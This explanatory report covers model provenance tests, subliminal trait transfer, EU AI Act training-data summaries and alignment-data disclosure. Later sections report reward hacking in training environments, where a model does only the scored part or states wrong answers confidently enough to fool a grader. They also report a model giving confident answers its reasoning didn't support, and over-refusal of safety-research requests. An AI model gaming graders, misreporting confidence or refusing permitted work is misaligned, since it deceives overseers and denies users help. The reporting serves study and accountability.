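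Cursor may well have thought of Composer 2 as mostly its own work, and the extra training did change its test results. But a customer's security team that heard of a flaw in Kimi K2.5 would still want to check Composer 2, and nothing in the announcement would have prompted them to. A base-model field in a required record would have forced Cursor to either name Kimi or make a false statement. Disclosure has remained partial since then. Composer 2.5 is also known to be built on Kimi, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the data for its additional pretraining and fine-tuning as undisclosed.

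### Inferring ancestry from the weights

The Composer discovery relied on a stray identifier. Without one, researchers can sometimes use statistics to work out which models a model was built from. Hashes can't identify the original model once someone has trained it further.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that the thousands of small computing units in each layer of a model can be shuffled without changing its answers, as long as the connecting weights are rearranged to match. Developers set the starting weights at random, and the usual training methods treat all the units alike, so every order of the units is equally likely. If two models began from separate random weights, there is no reason to expect unit 1 in the first to resemble unit 1 in the second, whereas the two will usually still be alike if one model is a fine-tuned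 copy of the other.

The test measures how similar the two models' weights are, then shuffles the units of one model many times and measures again after each shuffle. If there are *T* shuffles, and *k* of them produce a match at least as close as the original order did, then apart from a rule for breaking ties the result is

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*T* + 1)

If none of 99 shuffles matches as well as the original, *p* is 0.01. Two unrelated models would give a result that low only once in a hundred tries, so a tester can choose the rate of false alarms in advance. That rate holds whatever data the developers used.

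Zhu and colleagues also devised a faster version, which matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether the matches line up in order. They ran their tests on 21 models that share the design of Meta's Llama 7B. These formed 210 pairs of models, 69 of them related, and the tests identified all 69. For the related pairs in the results they highlight, the faster version gave values too small for the computer's number format. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as its ancestor Llama 2 was trained on. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2 70B.

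The results show that a model's name is a poor guide to which models it was built from. Vicuna 1.5 descends from Llama 2, but Vicuna 1.1 doesn't, and Llama 2 doesn't descend from the first Llama.

Someone can hide a model's origin from this test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test around two sets of weights in each layer that, as far as they can tell, must be shuffled in the same way for the model to keep working. The test pairs up units separately for each set and checks whether the two pairings agree. It has no mathematical guarantee, but it worked correctly on the 141 unrelated pairs and still found the connection after the researchers retrained single layers from scratch. It also works between models of different designs. The researchers used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta used to initialize the smaller Llama 3.2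 models.

Both tests require the weights of both models, so they can't be used on most commercial products. A positive result also doesn't show whether one model was built from the other, or which came first, since two models with a common parent look related too. Zhu and colleagues deliberately count a model trained only on another's answers as independent, so Rowan 1 in the invented example would count as independent.

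### Inferring ancestry from the answers

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a way to test whether one model was built from another that requires only the ability to send them prompts. The tester gives thousands of short random prompts to a suspect model and its possible parent, and counts how often both choose the same next token. Any two language models will agree some of the time, so the tester also compares the suspect with control models that are clearly not its ancestors. If the suspect agrees with its possible parent on 60% of prompts and with the closest control on 40%, for example, the tester checks whether chance could explain the gap. It reports a parent only if the suspect agrees with the possible parent more often than with every control, and it corrects for the number of comparisons to keep the risk of a chance result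 at 5%.

The researchers ran the test on more than 600 Hugging Face models. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90 to 95% of the parents it reported were correct, and it found 80 to 90% of the real ones. With more prompts, it found more real parents but also reported more false ones, because it began to pick up similarities unrelated to descent. For example, two medical models from unrelated companies may well give similar answers. When the researchers named a single suspected parent in advance, false reports almost disappeared.

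The test's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four controls picked at random, fewer than 10% of the reported parents were correct on the larger and more varied of the two collections. It would be unfair to accuse a company based on such a test without checking which controls the tester used.

Heavy retraining can also make a model's origin hard to detect from its outputs. Zhu and colleagues found that the outputs of CodeLlama, which descends from Llama 2, resembled Llama 2's less than those of some unrelated models did, though the weights still showed the connection clearly. Nikolić and colleagues tested only models of up to 4 billion parameters, far smaller than Kimi K2.5, and assumed that nobody was trying to fool the tester.

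Newer methods require different kinds of access. *Stemma* (2026) needs the probabilities that the suspected parent gives to each next token, but only ordinary text from the suspected derivative, so it suits a developer checking whether a rival's product comes from its own model. It allows for ordinary changes to the product around the model, but not for a company that detects the test prompts and alters its answers. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers exact tests like those for weights, and can also test whether a text came from a given model. But the tests are expensive and require the suspected parent's training data. Larkfield could run them privately, but an outside auditor usually couldn't.

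*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most existing methods either compare one pair of models at a time, using cut-offs chosen from experience, or pick the closest candidate. A model can have several parents, as merged models do, and picking only the closest would leave out the others.

For now, these tests work best for checking a specific suspicion about an openly released, fine-tuned model. They are a poor substitute for a declared link, particularly when a developer has used only another model's answers.

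### Why ancestry matters for behaviour

Experiments on what researchers call subliminal learning suggest that a link of that kind can matter even if the developer has read through the answers and removed anything objectionable. Cloud and colleagues first described the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their method. They told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with, for example, cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those numbers. Nothing in the data mentioned cats, yet the student sometimes came to prefer them. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

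Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer when teacher and student came from different base models. According to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), Cloud and colleagues' explanation was that when both models start from the same weights, learning to imitate the teacher on any subject pushes the student's weights in roughly the direction the teacher's had moved, so the student also picks up some of the teacher's other habits.

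Skills can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that had learned to count letters answered thousands of unrelated instructions, and a student model with the same base trained on its answers. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose by 16.8 percentage points over the base model, and in a variant that trained only some of the weights, it rose by 32.5 points, to 59.8%. A student with a different base, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, almost the same as before training.

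Tang and colleagues have since shown that a shared base isn't strictly necessary. They used small models from the Pythia family, whose developers released versions that differ only in their random starting weights or the order of their training data. They counted a student as affected if, after training on the teacher's numbers, it gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any student in the comparison group.

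| Teacher and student | Students affected | Median rise among those affected |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different design (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect was much stronger within the same model, although a few students with quite different starting points also changed a lot. The largest rise among students that shared neither starting weights nor data order was 61.1 points. Tang and colleagues got the effect while training all the weights. LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, therefore can't be the whole explanation, contrary to the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*.

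These cases are artificial, since the researchers deliberately gave the teachers strong preferences, and Tang and colleagues' main experiments used models with only 160 million parameters. The results don't show that every model trained on another's answers shares its character. But they make it less reassuring when a developer says, as many do, that it has filtered its synthetic data, because the lists of numbers contained nothing a filter could catch.

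Testing the teacher isn't a complete safeguard either. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents specially written to make them prefer bears. Teachers trained on documents that stated the preference at the start were about as biased as those trained on documents that stated it at the end, but they passed on much less of the bias. A developer who measured only the teachers' preferences would have expected similar students from both, so judging what a teacher may pass on also requires knowing what it was trained on.

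A record should therefore name any model whose answers went into the training data, give its version, and link to that model's record, so that readers can check whether teacher and student share a base. OpenAI's entries for GPT-6 Astra allow a rough version of this check. If Astra started from new weights, as the entry on model dependencies implies, the experiments so far suggest a weaker risk of hidden transfer than if OpenAI had built it on one of the GPT models that supplied its synthetic data.

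## Summarising the training data for the public

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. This includes developers of free and open-source models. Anyone can read the summary, whereas only officials and customers receive the EU's Model Documentation Form. OpenAI named the GPT models that generated Astra's synthetic data in its summary.

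For new models, the duty began on August 2, 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. Providers of older models have until August 2, 2027. They may omit information they can't recover without disproportionate effort if they justify the omission.

Providers fill in the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which the Commission published nine days before the duty began. The Commission expects copyright holders, and people whose personal data may be in a model, to use the summaries to enforce their rights. It also intends them for researchers and for companies that want to know whether a model's training data covers the languages their customers speak.

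### What providers have to fill in

The template begins with the provider, the model and any existing models that the provider modified to make it. The provider then describes the data as a whole, including its languages and the latest date of collection, and ticks a size range for each type of content. For text, the ranges are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The middle range would cover both the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's first training pass and a collection three thousand times smaller.

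The longest part of the template takes the sources one by one.

| Source | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset, and a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
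| Websites the provider crawled | Names and behaviour of the crawlers, dates, types of site, and the domains that supplied the most content |
| User data | Whether the provider used conversations with its models or data from its other services, and which services |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that generated it, or information about them if they aren't on the market |
| Anything else | A description in the provider's own words |

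The summary covers every stage of training, including post-training. Larkfield's 180,000 preference pairs would go in the last row, where a sentence or two would probably be enough.

EU copyright law lets companies copy works for text and data mining unless the rightsholder has opted out, so the provider has to explain how it detected and respected opt-outs. Finally, it describes how it kept illegal material out of the data, for example with keyword lists or classifiers.

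The provider must publish the summary by the day the model goes on the market, in a clearly visible place on its website and wherever else it distributes the model. If it later trains the model on more data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Several models can share a summary only if their separate summaries would be identical. Otherwise, a model built on an earlier one can have a short summary of the added data, with a link to the earlier model's summary.

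### What the template lets them leave out

The Act's preamble describes the summary as "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed", partly to protect trade secrets. The Commission therefore doesn't ask for the proportions of the training mix, so readers can't tell from a summary whether news articles made up 1% or 30% of the text.

Open Future, a European digital-policy organisation, had sent the Commission a blueprint with exact figures for the size and composition of datasets. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, Open Future recognises its own categories of data source in the final template but objects that the Commission replaced the exact figures with broad ranges.

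The definition of a "large" public dataset also lets providers leave sizeable datasets unnamed. A dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of that type that the provider used. If Larkfield trained a model on 4 trillion tokens of public text, it would have to name only datasets of more than 120 billion tokens. A collection of a million books, at 100,000 tokens each, comes to 100 billion tokens, so Larkfield could leave it unnamed and cover it in a general description of its smaller datasets.

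For websites, providers rank the domains by how much content they took from each and list the top 10%. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large company that had crawled 50,000 domains would list 5,000, and a small one 1,000. Because some sites hold far more text than others, the list may account for most of the text, but nine in ten site owners won't find their domain on it. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell these owners on request whether they used content from a particular domain. Some people found the 10% rule itself unclear, judging by MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*.

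The requirement to list domains applies only to sites that the provider crawled itself or paid someone to crawl. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers train on, counts as a public dataset, so a company that took all its web text from there could name the archive without listing any domains.

A current court case suggests why publishers care. Like Company, which runs several Hungarian websites, claims that Google used its articles to train Gemini. According to Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*, the Advocate General advised the EU's Court of Justice to set aside the questions about training because there was no evidence that Google had trained on the articles. A list of domains could have supplied that evidence. Like Company might still have lost the argument, though, because the Advocate General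 also thought the exception for text and data mining generally permits training unless the rightsholder has opted out.

In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) raises a more basic objection to this law and a similar one in California. He argues that a list of contents won't make companies accountable while their practices, standards and reasons for choosing the data stay hidden. Larkfield could name every dataset it used without explaining why nobody had removed the medical letters from Larkfield Dialogues 3. But the person who wrote one of those letters needs the list before an explanation, and most providers' lists are still incomplete.

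### Grading the summaries

The Commission didn't publish a standard for judging whether a summary is good enough, but *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) proposes one. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and Gahntz works at Mozilla, which funded the project.

They broke the template into 242 small checks. The single field for the provider's name and contact details, for instance, became two checks. Each check belongs to one of six qualities, and the qualities feed into two separate grades:

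- **Transparency:** clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness
- **Usefulness:** accessibility (how easily people can find and navigate the information) and comprehension (whether the intended readers can understand it)

An evaluator gives each answer 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is not, then multiplies the score by a weight for the question's importance. Averages of these scores, converted to percentages, determine the letter grades. Questions that don't apply to a model are excluded, but optional questions count because the researchers wanted to reward providers who volunteer more information. A provider that answers only the compulsory questions can therefore lose marks.

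A summary's grades for transparency and usefulness can differ widely. Aleph Alpha's summary for its Kolibri-1 model has an A+ for transparency and a C+ for usefulness, while Adobe's for Firefly has a C+ for transparency and a B+ for usefulness.

When the researchers searched in January 2026, they found only four summaries, plus a file for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled one. Microsoft called the file a "data summary" and never claimed that it met the legal requirement. It had also released Phi-4 before August 2025, so a summary wasn't yet due.

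| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

These percentages look more exact than they are. Blankvoort and colleagues describe the overall score as the average of the section scores, but SmolLM's five usefulness scores average about 70%, not 86%. The calculation probably includes weighting that they don't describe, and the difference is large enough to change a letter grade. One evaluator scored each summary and the second checked the result with the first, which is weaker than two people scoring independently. No copyright holders or other intended readers took part, so the usefulness grade is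 the researchers' estimate of how useful a summary would be.

A high grade can also mean that the template required little disclosure from the provider. Bria AI wrote that it trained its model only on licensed data, for which the template requires providers to tick two boxes but not to name licensors. Its summary scored 100% for transparency on private data. The evaluators also judged correctness from the documents, without access to the training data, so a well-written false summary could have scored well.

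The method works better for finding the weak parts of a summary. These are the transparency scores for the best and worst of the first five:

| Part of the summary | Apertus | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The document as a whole | 87% | 87% |
| General information | 75% | 71% |
| Public datasets | 100% | 4% |
| Private datasets | 100% | 54% |
| Crawled websites | 100% | 0% |
| User data | 100% | 0% |
| Synthetic and other data | 100% | 9% |
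| Rights and illegal content | 100% | 52% |

The Swiss team's document was more complete than Microsoft's, though someone who read only the first page or so might have thought them about equally good. The Swiss team answered every field, marked those that didn't apply, and lost a few points for including irrelevant material. Microsoft left out whole fields, including those on the sources and uses of personal data. When asked whether it had trained on public data, it answered that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

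### From five summaries to eighty

None of the largest developers had published a summary when the researchers first looked. In March 2026, Tech Policy Press's *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* named OpenAI, Google and xAI among those that had failed to publish one. Some companies had disclosed a little about their training data in other documents. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, quoted in Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, listed broad categories such as data that Google "acquires or generates in the course of its business operations".

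Many more summaries appeared around the start of enforcement. On August 7, 2026, the AI Accountability Lab reported 39 in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By December 2, the list on its *GPAI Training Transparency* page had grown to 80, and the lab had graded 64 of them. Microsoft had published 12 of the 16 ungraded summaries, several of them for its early Phi models.

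Most of the 64 graded summaries are mediocre by the lab's standard. Forty-six received a grade in the C range for transparency, and 27 received a D or worse for usefulness.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
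| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

The half-grade difference between Astra and Fable 5.1 is too small to mean much, given how the lab calculates the scores. The gap between either of them and Apertus is more likely to be meaningful. OpenAI gave specific answers in some fields, including the one on synthetic data. But every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta received a D+ for usefulness, probably because each company reuses much of its wording from one model to the next.

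Small teams and public projects wrote nearly all the best summaries, although they have far fewer lawyers. A team that trains on public datasets and releases its weights can name its sources without helping competitors much, whereas a company that has spent heavily on private data would reveal something valuable to them. That could explain why a company gives only a brief answer about licensed data, which the template allows, but not why it would leave out something the template requires, such as the list of domains.

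The lab also lists models that it thinks need a summary but for which it couldn't find one. The list had 20 models in August and 46 in December, including 14 from Google, six from Anthropic and four from OpenAI. Developers kept releasing models, so the increase doesn't show that compliance got worse.

The grades and this list are the researchers' own judgement, and they call their analysis of the missing summaries preliminary. For instance, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, but the researchers found none for GPT-5.6 Sol. They think Sol might not need its own summary if OpenAI built it from Luna and the two don't differ significantly. They decided to treat such models as separate in future assessments, but a regulator could reasonably decide otherwise.

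### Faults that recur

The lab's August review described the same faults in many providers' summaries. Most of these providers named Common Crawl without saying which edition they had used. Common Crawl publishes its archive in dated editions, so a newspaper that knew the edition could look up whether its pages were included. Without the date, the newspaper can't tell from the summary, because providers don't have to list the domains inside a public dataset.

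According to the lab, no provider had listed the websites it crawled, even though the template explicitly calls for them. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments to train Claude, and the lab found nothing about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary.

Some companies, including Mistral, didn't name their crawlers either. Site owners need those names to block a crawler through robots.txt, the file in which a site lists the pages that crawlers should avoid. According to techUK (2026), a British trade association, companies that sign the copyright part of the EU's Code of Practice separately commit to publishing enough information for rightsholders to identify their crawlers, and to notifying rightsholders automatically when that information changes.

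Vague wording was another common problem. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter out illegal content, which would be true whether or not it had used them on the model in question. Anthropic gave a date up to which it had collected "some data". A reader can't tell from that when Anthropic collected the rest. xAI's summary for Grok didn't mention removing child sexual abuse material in the section meant for such measures.

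The Commission allows several models to share a summary only if each model's summary would have identical contents. The Swiss summary for Apertus covers four models and earned an A. Google published single summaries for broad groups such as the "Gemini Pro family", although the lab thought the models in them differed significantly. When models with different training data share a summary, readers can't tell which model learned from what. Anthropic and Mistral wrote separate summaries for models in the same family, and the lab found important differences between them.

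Many summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation, and the lab's researchers found some other companies' pages only by accident. The AI Accountability Lab's *Recommendations* include a central portal run by the AI Office, where providers would fill in an online form. The lab also wants more fields with fixed types of answer, because providers filled in the Commission's Word document so differently that the results took a lot of work to compare. The Commission has said it intends to offer the template as an online form. With an online form and a central portal, software could find every summary that names a particular dataset, as it could with the structured records described earlier.

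### How providers and the Commission have responded

According to Blankvoort and colleagues, Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv in January 2026 that they were working to understand the requirements, and Mistral didn't reply. All three have since published summaries. The researchers also offered to discuss their findings with the four providers whose summaries they had graded, but only the Apertus team had answered by the time the researchers wrote the paper. It accepted the criticisms and promised to take them into account in its next summary. The lab gave the summary for Apertus 1.5 a B+ for transparency, slightly lower than the first summary's grade.

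Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reports that the Commission has also questioned whether the leading companies comply. In August 2026 the Commission used its enforcement powers under the Act for the first time and asked leading developers for information about security, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The AI Accountability Lab, citing Euractiv, says the AI Office is looking into the public summaries in particular.

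The lab concluded in August that most providers "are trying to box-tick their way out of actual compliance obligations", but the grades can't establish motives. Google and OpenAI's explanation was plausible in January, when the template was six months old and nobody had much experience with it. It is less convincing for the missing domain lists, because the instruction to provide one is explicit, even if its scope is in doubt.

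The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly and can demand changes. It won't check whether particular works are in the training data, so a photographer who suspects a company trained on her pictures will still have to ask the company or go to court.

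## Recording the data and rules used to shape behaviour

The preference pairs that Larkfield could cover in a sentence or two of its public summary are a tiny part of the text that Alder Chat learned from, but they strongly affect how it talks to people. A record that covered alignment data properly would have entries for each of these parts:

| Part | What a useful entry contains |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Number of examples, who or what wrote them, how the developer chose them, and a link if they are public |
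| Preference data | Number of comparisons, which models wrote the answers, and who chose between them |
| Instructions to annotators | The full text and its date |
| Reward models and graders | What each one scores, which model it was built from, and what it can see |
| Reinforcement learning environments | Kinds of task and their shares, the scoring method, and known faults |
| Synthetic data | Name and version of the model that wrote it |
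| Behaviour specification | The version in force, and how the developer used it in training |

### How one judgement changes a model

Demonstrations are the worked examples that a model imitates in supervised fine-tuning. The model picks up the habits as well as the knowledge of whoever wrote the examples, so it matters whether the writers were lawyers, students or another language model.

Preference data shapes behaviour less directly. Suppose a tenant asks whether her landlord can make her leave by Friday. One draft answer from Alder Chat is that he can't and she should ignore him. Another is that it depends on where she lives and what her contract says, with advice on how to find out. Larkfield shows both to an annotator instructed to pick "the more helpful answer". He picks the first because it answers the question.

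Larkfield then uses all its pairs to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. A common method converts the scores of two answers, *r*₁ and *r*₂, into the probability that a person would choose the first:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

If the tenant's two answers start with equal scores, the probability is 50%. Training raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's. If the scores end up at 1.2 and 0.4, the probability is about 69%.

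A single pair makes almost no difference, but if annotators chose the more confident answer in thousands of pairs, the reward model will tend to score confident answers higher, even on subjects none of the pairs covered. During reinforcement learning, Alder Chat writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. After training, Alder Chat gives more people a flat yes or no, including some who needed to hear "it depends". Larkfield could also skip the reward model and train Alder Chat directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO), which carries much the same risk.

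The annotators' instructions would help readers see this, but Alder Chat's record contains only "180,000 pairs, compared by people". If Larkfield had told annotators to prefer answers that acknowledge uncertainty, the annotator might well have chosen the second answer. A summary such as "annotators chose the better response" would fit either set of instructions, so the field should contain the exact text of the instructions.

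Pairs are only one form of feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) distinguishes six: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of what is good or bad, and preferences between descriptions. These would make a sensible fixed list for a schema, with "other" at the end, since the paper calls its selection non-exhaustive and people also give feedback without meaning to, for instance by asking the same question again.

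### Graders, environments and written rules

Developers can't pay people to judge every answer during reinforcement learning, so they automate most of the scoring. When a task has a checkable result, such as a sum or a program, ordinary software can score it. For other tasks, developers often use a grader, a language model that reads what the model did and scores it.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the largest OLMo 2 model didn't need a reward model for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, because its developers had switched to a different training algorithm. A reward model entry of "not applicable" would therefore be accurate for that model but not for the smaller OLMo 2 models.

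The scoring takes place inside an environment, which combines a task, the tools the model may use and the code that decides the reward. Environments often have loopholes that let a model earn the reward without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. In its risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that it found and fixed many faulty environments before training but missed others. It also tested its monitoring on a set of realistic hacks, and the monitoring reliably caught about 90% of them. The missed hacks included doing only the scored part of a task and stating a wrong answer so confidently that a grader accepted it.

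Readers would learn little about such faults from a count of environments, and nothing about what the prompts in them contained. Anthropic sometimes uses inoculation prompts to tell the model during training that a particular shortcut is allowed, so that a model which takes the shortcut is less likely to learn to misbehave more generally. One of the hacks in the test went unflagged because an inoculation prompt allowed it.

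The proportions of the data also affect behaviour. Anthropic traced one model's excessive refusals of requests for help with AI safety research to an imbalance between existing safety datasets. Prompts written in a certain style had come to trigger refusals. Someone reading the examples one at a time could have missed the problem, because each may have looked harmless. Recording each dataset's share of the mix would at least give readers a starting point for investigating such problems.

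The most useful fact to record about synthetic data is which model generated it, as the experiments on hidden transfer between models suggest. In its account of the training data, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions synthetic data "generated by other models" but doesn't name those models.

The last part, the behaviour specification, is the developer's published statement of how its models should behave. It can contain broad values, guidance for particular situations and rules without exceptions. Anthropic's specification, Claude's constitution, includes such rules, called hard constraints, which Claude must follow even when it considers them unethical. Anthropic reports in the Claude Sonnet 5 system card that this model was its first to criticise that requirement.

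A link to the specification doesn't show how the developer used it. Developers can give a specification to annotators, write demonstrations from it, or have a grader score answers against it. Anthropic's statement that Opus 5's post-training aimed at the constitution's values is consistent with all of these. If Larkfield's specification required Alder Chat to admit when an answer depended on missing facts, a reader who also had the annotators' instructions could see that the two conflicted. Only testing can show whether Alder Chat followed the specification.

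### What developers disclose today

The fullest records come from developers who release the data itself. Ettinger and colleagues gave each stage of Olmo 3's post-training its own named datasets, in a collection called Dolci. Outsiders have used these datasets to repeat the training. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of methods for detecting what a model was trained on, reran the fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning of the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, starting each stage from a version the Olmo team had released.

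Their work also shows why the size of a dataset can mislead. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model wrote eight answers to each prompt and learned from the differences between their scores. If all eight got the same score, the model learned nothing from that prompt. The researchers therefore kept a list of the prompts the model had learned from, and chose their test examples only from that list. A developer describing the data that shaped a model should ideally report how many prompts the model learned from as well as the full count.

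Even with open data, repeating a training run exactly is difficult. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes how researchers rebuilt the post-training of OLMo 2 with the original scripts. In fine-tuning, their version of the software by default averaged the model's errors over each small batch, but the log of an original run showed that OLMo 2's developers had added them up. Averaging gives a batch of short answers as much weight as a batch of long ones, whereas adding gives the long answers more. The difference didn't spoil the researchers' comparison, because they treated both of their own models the same way.

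A dataset name in the original log now redirects to another name. This caused no problem here, but a record would be safer with a hash of the data, the exact version of the code and every setting, including those left at their defaults.

Developers of the leading commercial models describe their alignment data in system cards. The parts of the Opus 5 card on training data and crowd workers omit amounts, the instructions to annotators, and any breakdown by type of task.

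Anthropic discloses much more about how Opus 5 behaved during training. It used software to summarise about 1.5 million attempts at tasks across thousands of environments in the final phase of training. Claude models then read about 400 transcripts in full, and a person checked the noteworthy claims. The clearest problem was that Opus 5 often gave a confident answer that its own reasoning didn't support. In one case, it had to score how likely a program was to compile. It repeatedly settled on 0.85 in its reasoning, then submitted 0.82 without explanation.

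An outsider can learn from this what to watch for in Opus 5, but not why it behaves this way. One possible cause is a grader that rewards confident guesses, like the one in the test on Mythos Preview. To identify the cause, readers would need to know how the graders worked and whether the model earned a reward in these cases. Anthropic prints three examples in its review of the training data but reports the reward outcome for only one. In that example, the model fixed a bug without being asked and got no reward.

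In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI explains that its reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to think before they answer. It also lists information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate" among its data sources. That phrase doesn't specify whether the users' material served as demonstrations, preference judgements or ordinary text.

Others disclose even less. Cursor, for example, has not disclosed the fine-tuning data for Composer 2.5. This may not matter much to someone choosing a coding model if the model passes the right tests, but it matters more when the model starts behaving oddly and the buyer wants to know whether to expect the same behaviour elsewhere.

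### What outsiders have found in preference data

Open preference data contains patterns that its collectors may not have intended. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find such patterns without specifying them in advance, and applied it to seven widely used datasets.

The researchers' software first turns the two answers in each pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, then learns to express these differences using 32 features, with about four active in any one pair. A language model describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", based on five pairs in which the feature is strong. The researchers keep the description only if it also fits pairs that the language model wasn't given. Finally, they estimate how much each feature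 changes an answer's chance of being chosen, after allowing for length.

These are some of the results:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 points |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
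| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| PRISM | Won't express personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 points |

The HH-RLHF annotators, like the one in the landlord example, disliked uncertainty. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on such data may learn to avoid expressing uncertainty at all, and they cite earlier research that found training on HH-RLHF makes models more overconfident.

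LMArena, where visitors compare the answers of different models, has a more serious problem. Its users strongly disliked refusals, but when researchers examined the comparisons, they found that many of the refusals were correct and the preferred answer was often unsafe. HH-RLHF records the opposite preference, so a developer who mixed the two would be training a model on contradictory judgements. A record that listed only "public preference datasets" would not reveal this.

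A strong pattern can also be easy to misread. Annotators for Community Alignment disliked answers that mentioned sustainability, and after looking at examples, the researchers concluded that this was because the subject had nothing to do with the question. The annotators' politics don't seem to explain the pattern, since 75% of them placed themselves in the centre or on the left. A reward model might still learn to give answers lower scores for mentioning sustainability, even where it is relevant.

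What a model can learn from a dataset depends partly on who or what wrote the answers. The annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment had the same instructions, but PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's answers came from one model asked to give answers with diverse values, and differed more in content. If both answers in every pair express the same values, people's choices can't reveal which values they prefer. The record should therefore include the source of the answers as well as the annotators' instructions.

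Knowing about a fault also makes it possible to fix it. Movva and colleagues trained one reward model on the original LMArena data and others on copies with up to 1,000 of the choices most affected by the dislike of refusals reversed. On a safety test where guessing would score 25%, the model trained on the original data scored 8.9%, and the one trained with 1,000 choices reversed scored 46.2%. Performance on other subjects stayed about the same.

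On average, the features achieved about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing, so a good part of people's preferences remains unexplained. The results are also only correlations. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those about mathematics or code, where much of today's reinforcement learning takes place. They did, however, compare their descriptions with reasons that some annotators had written, and 60% of the reasons matched at least one active feature, against 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

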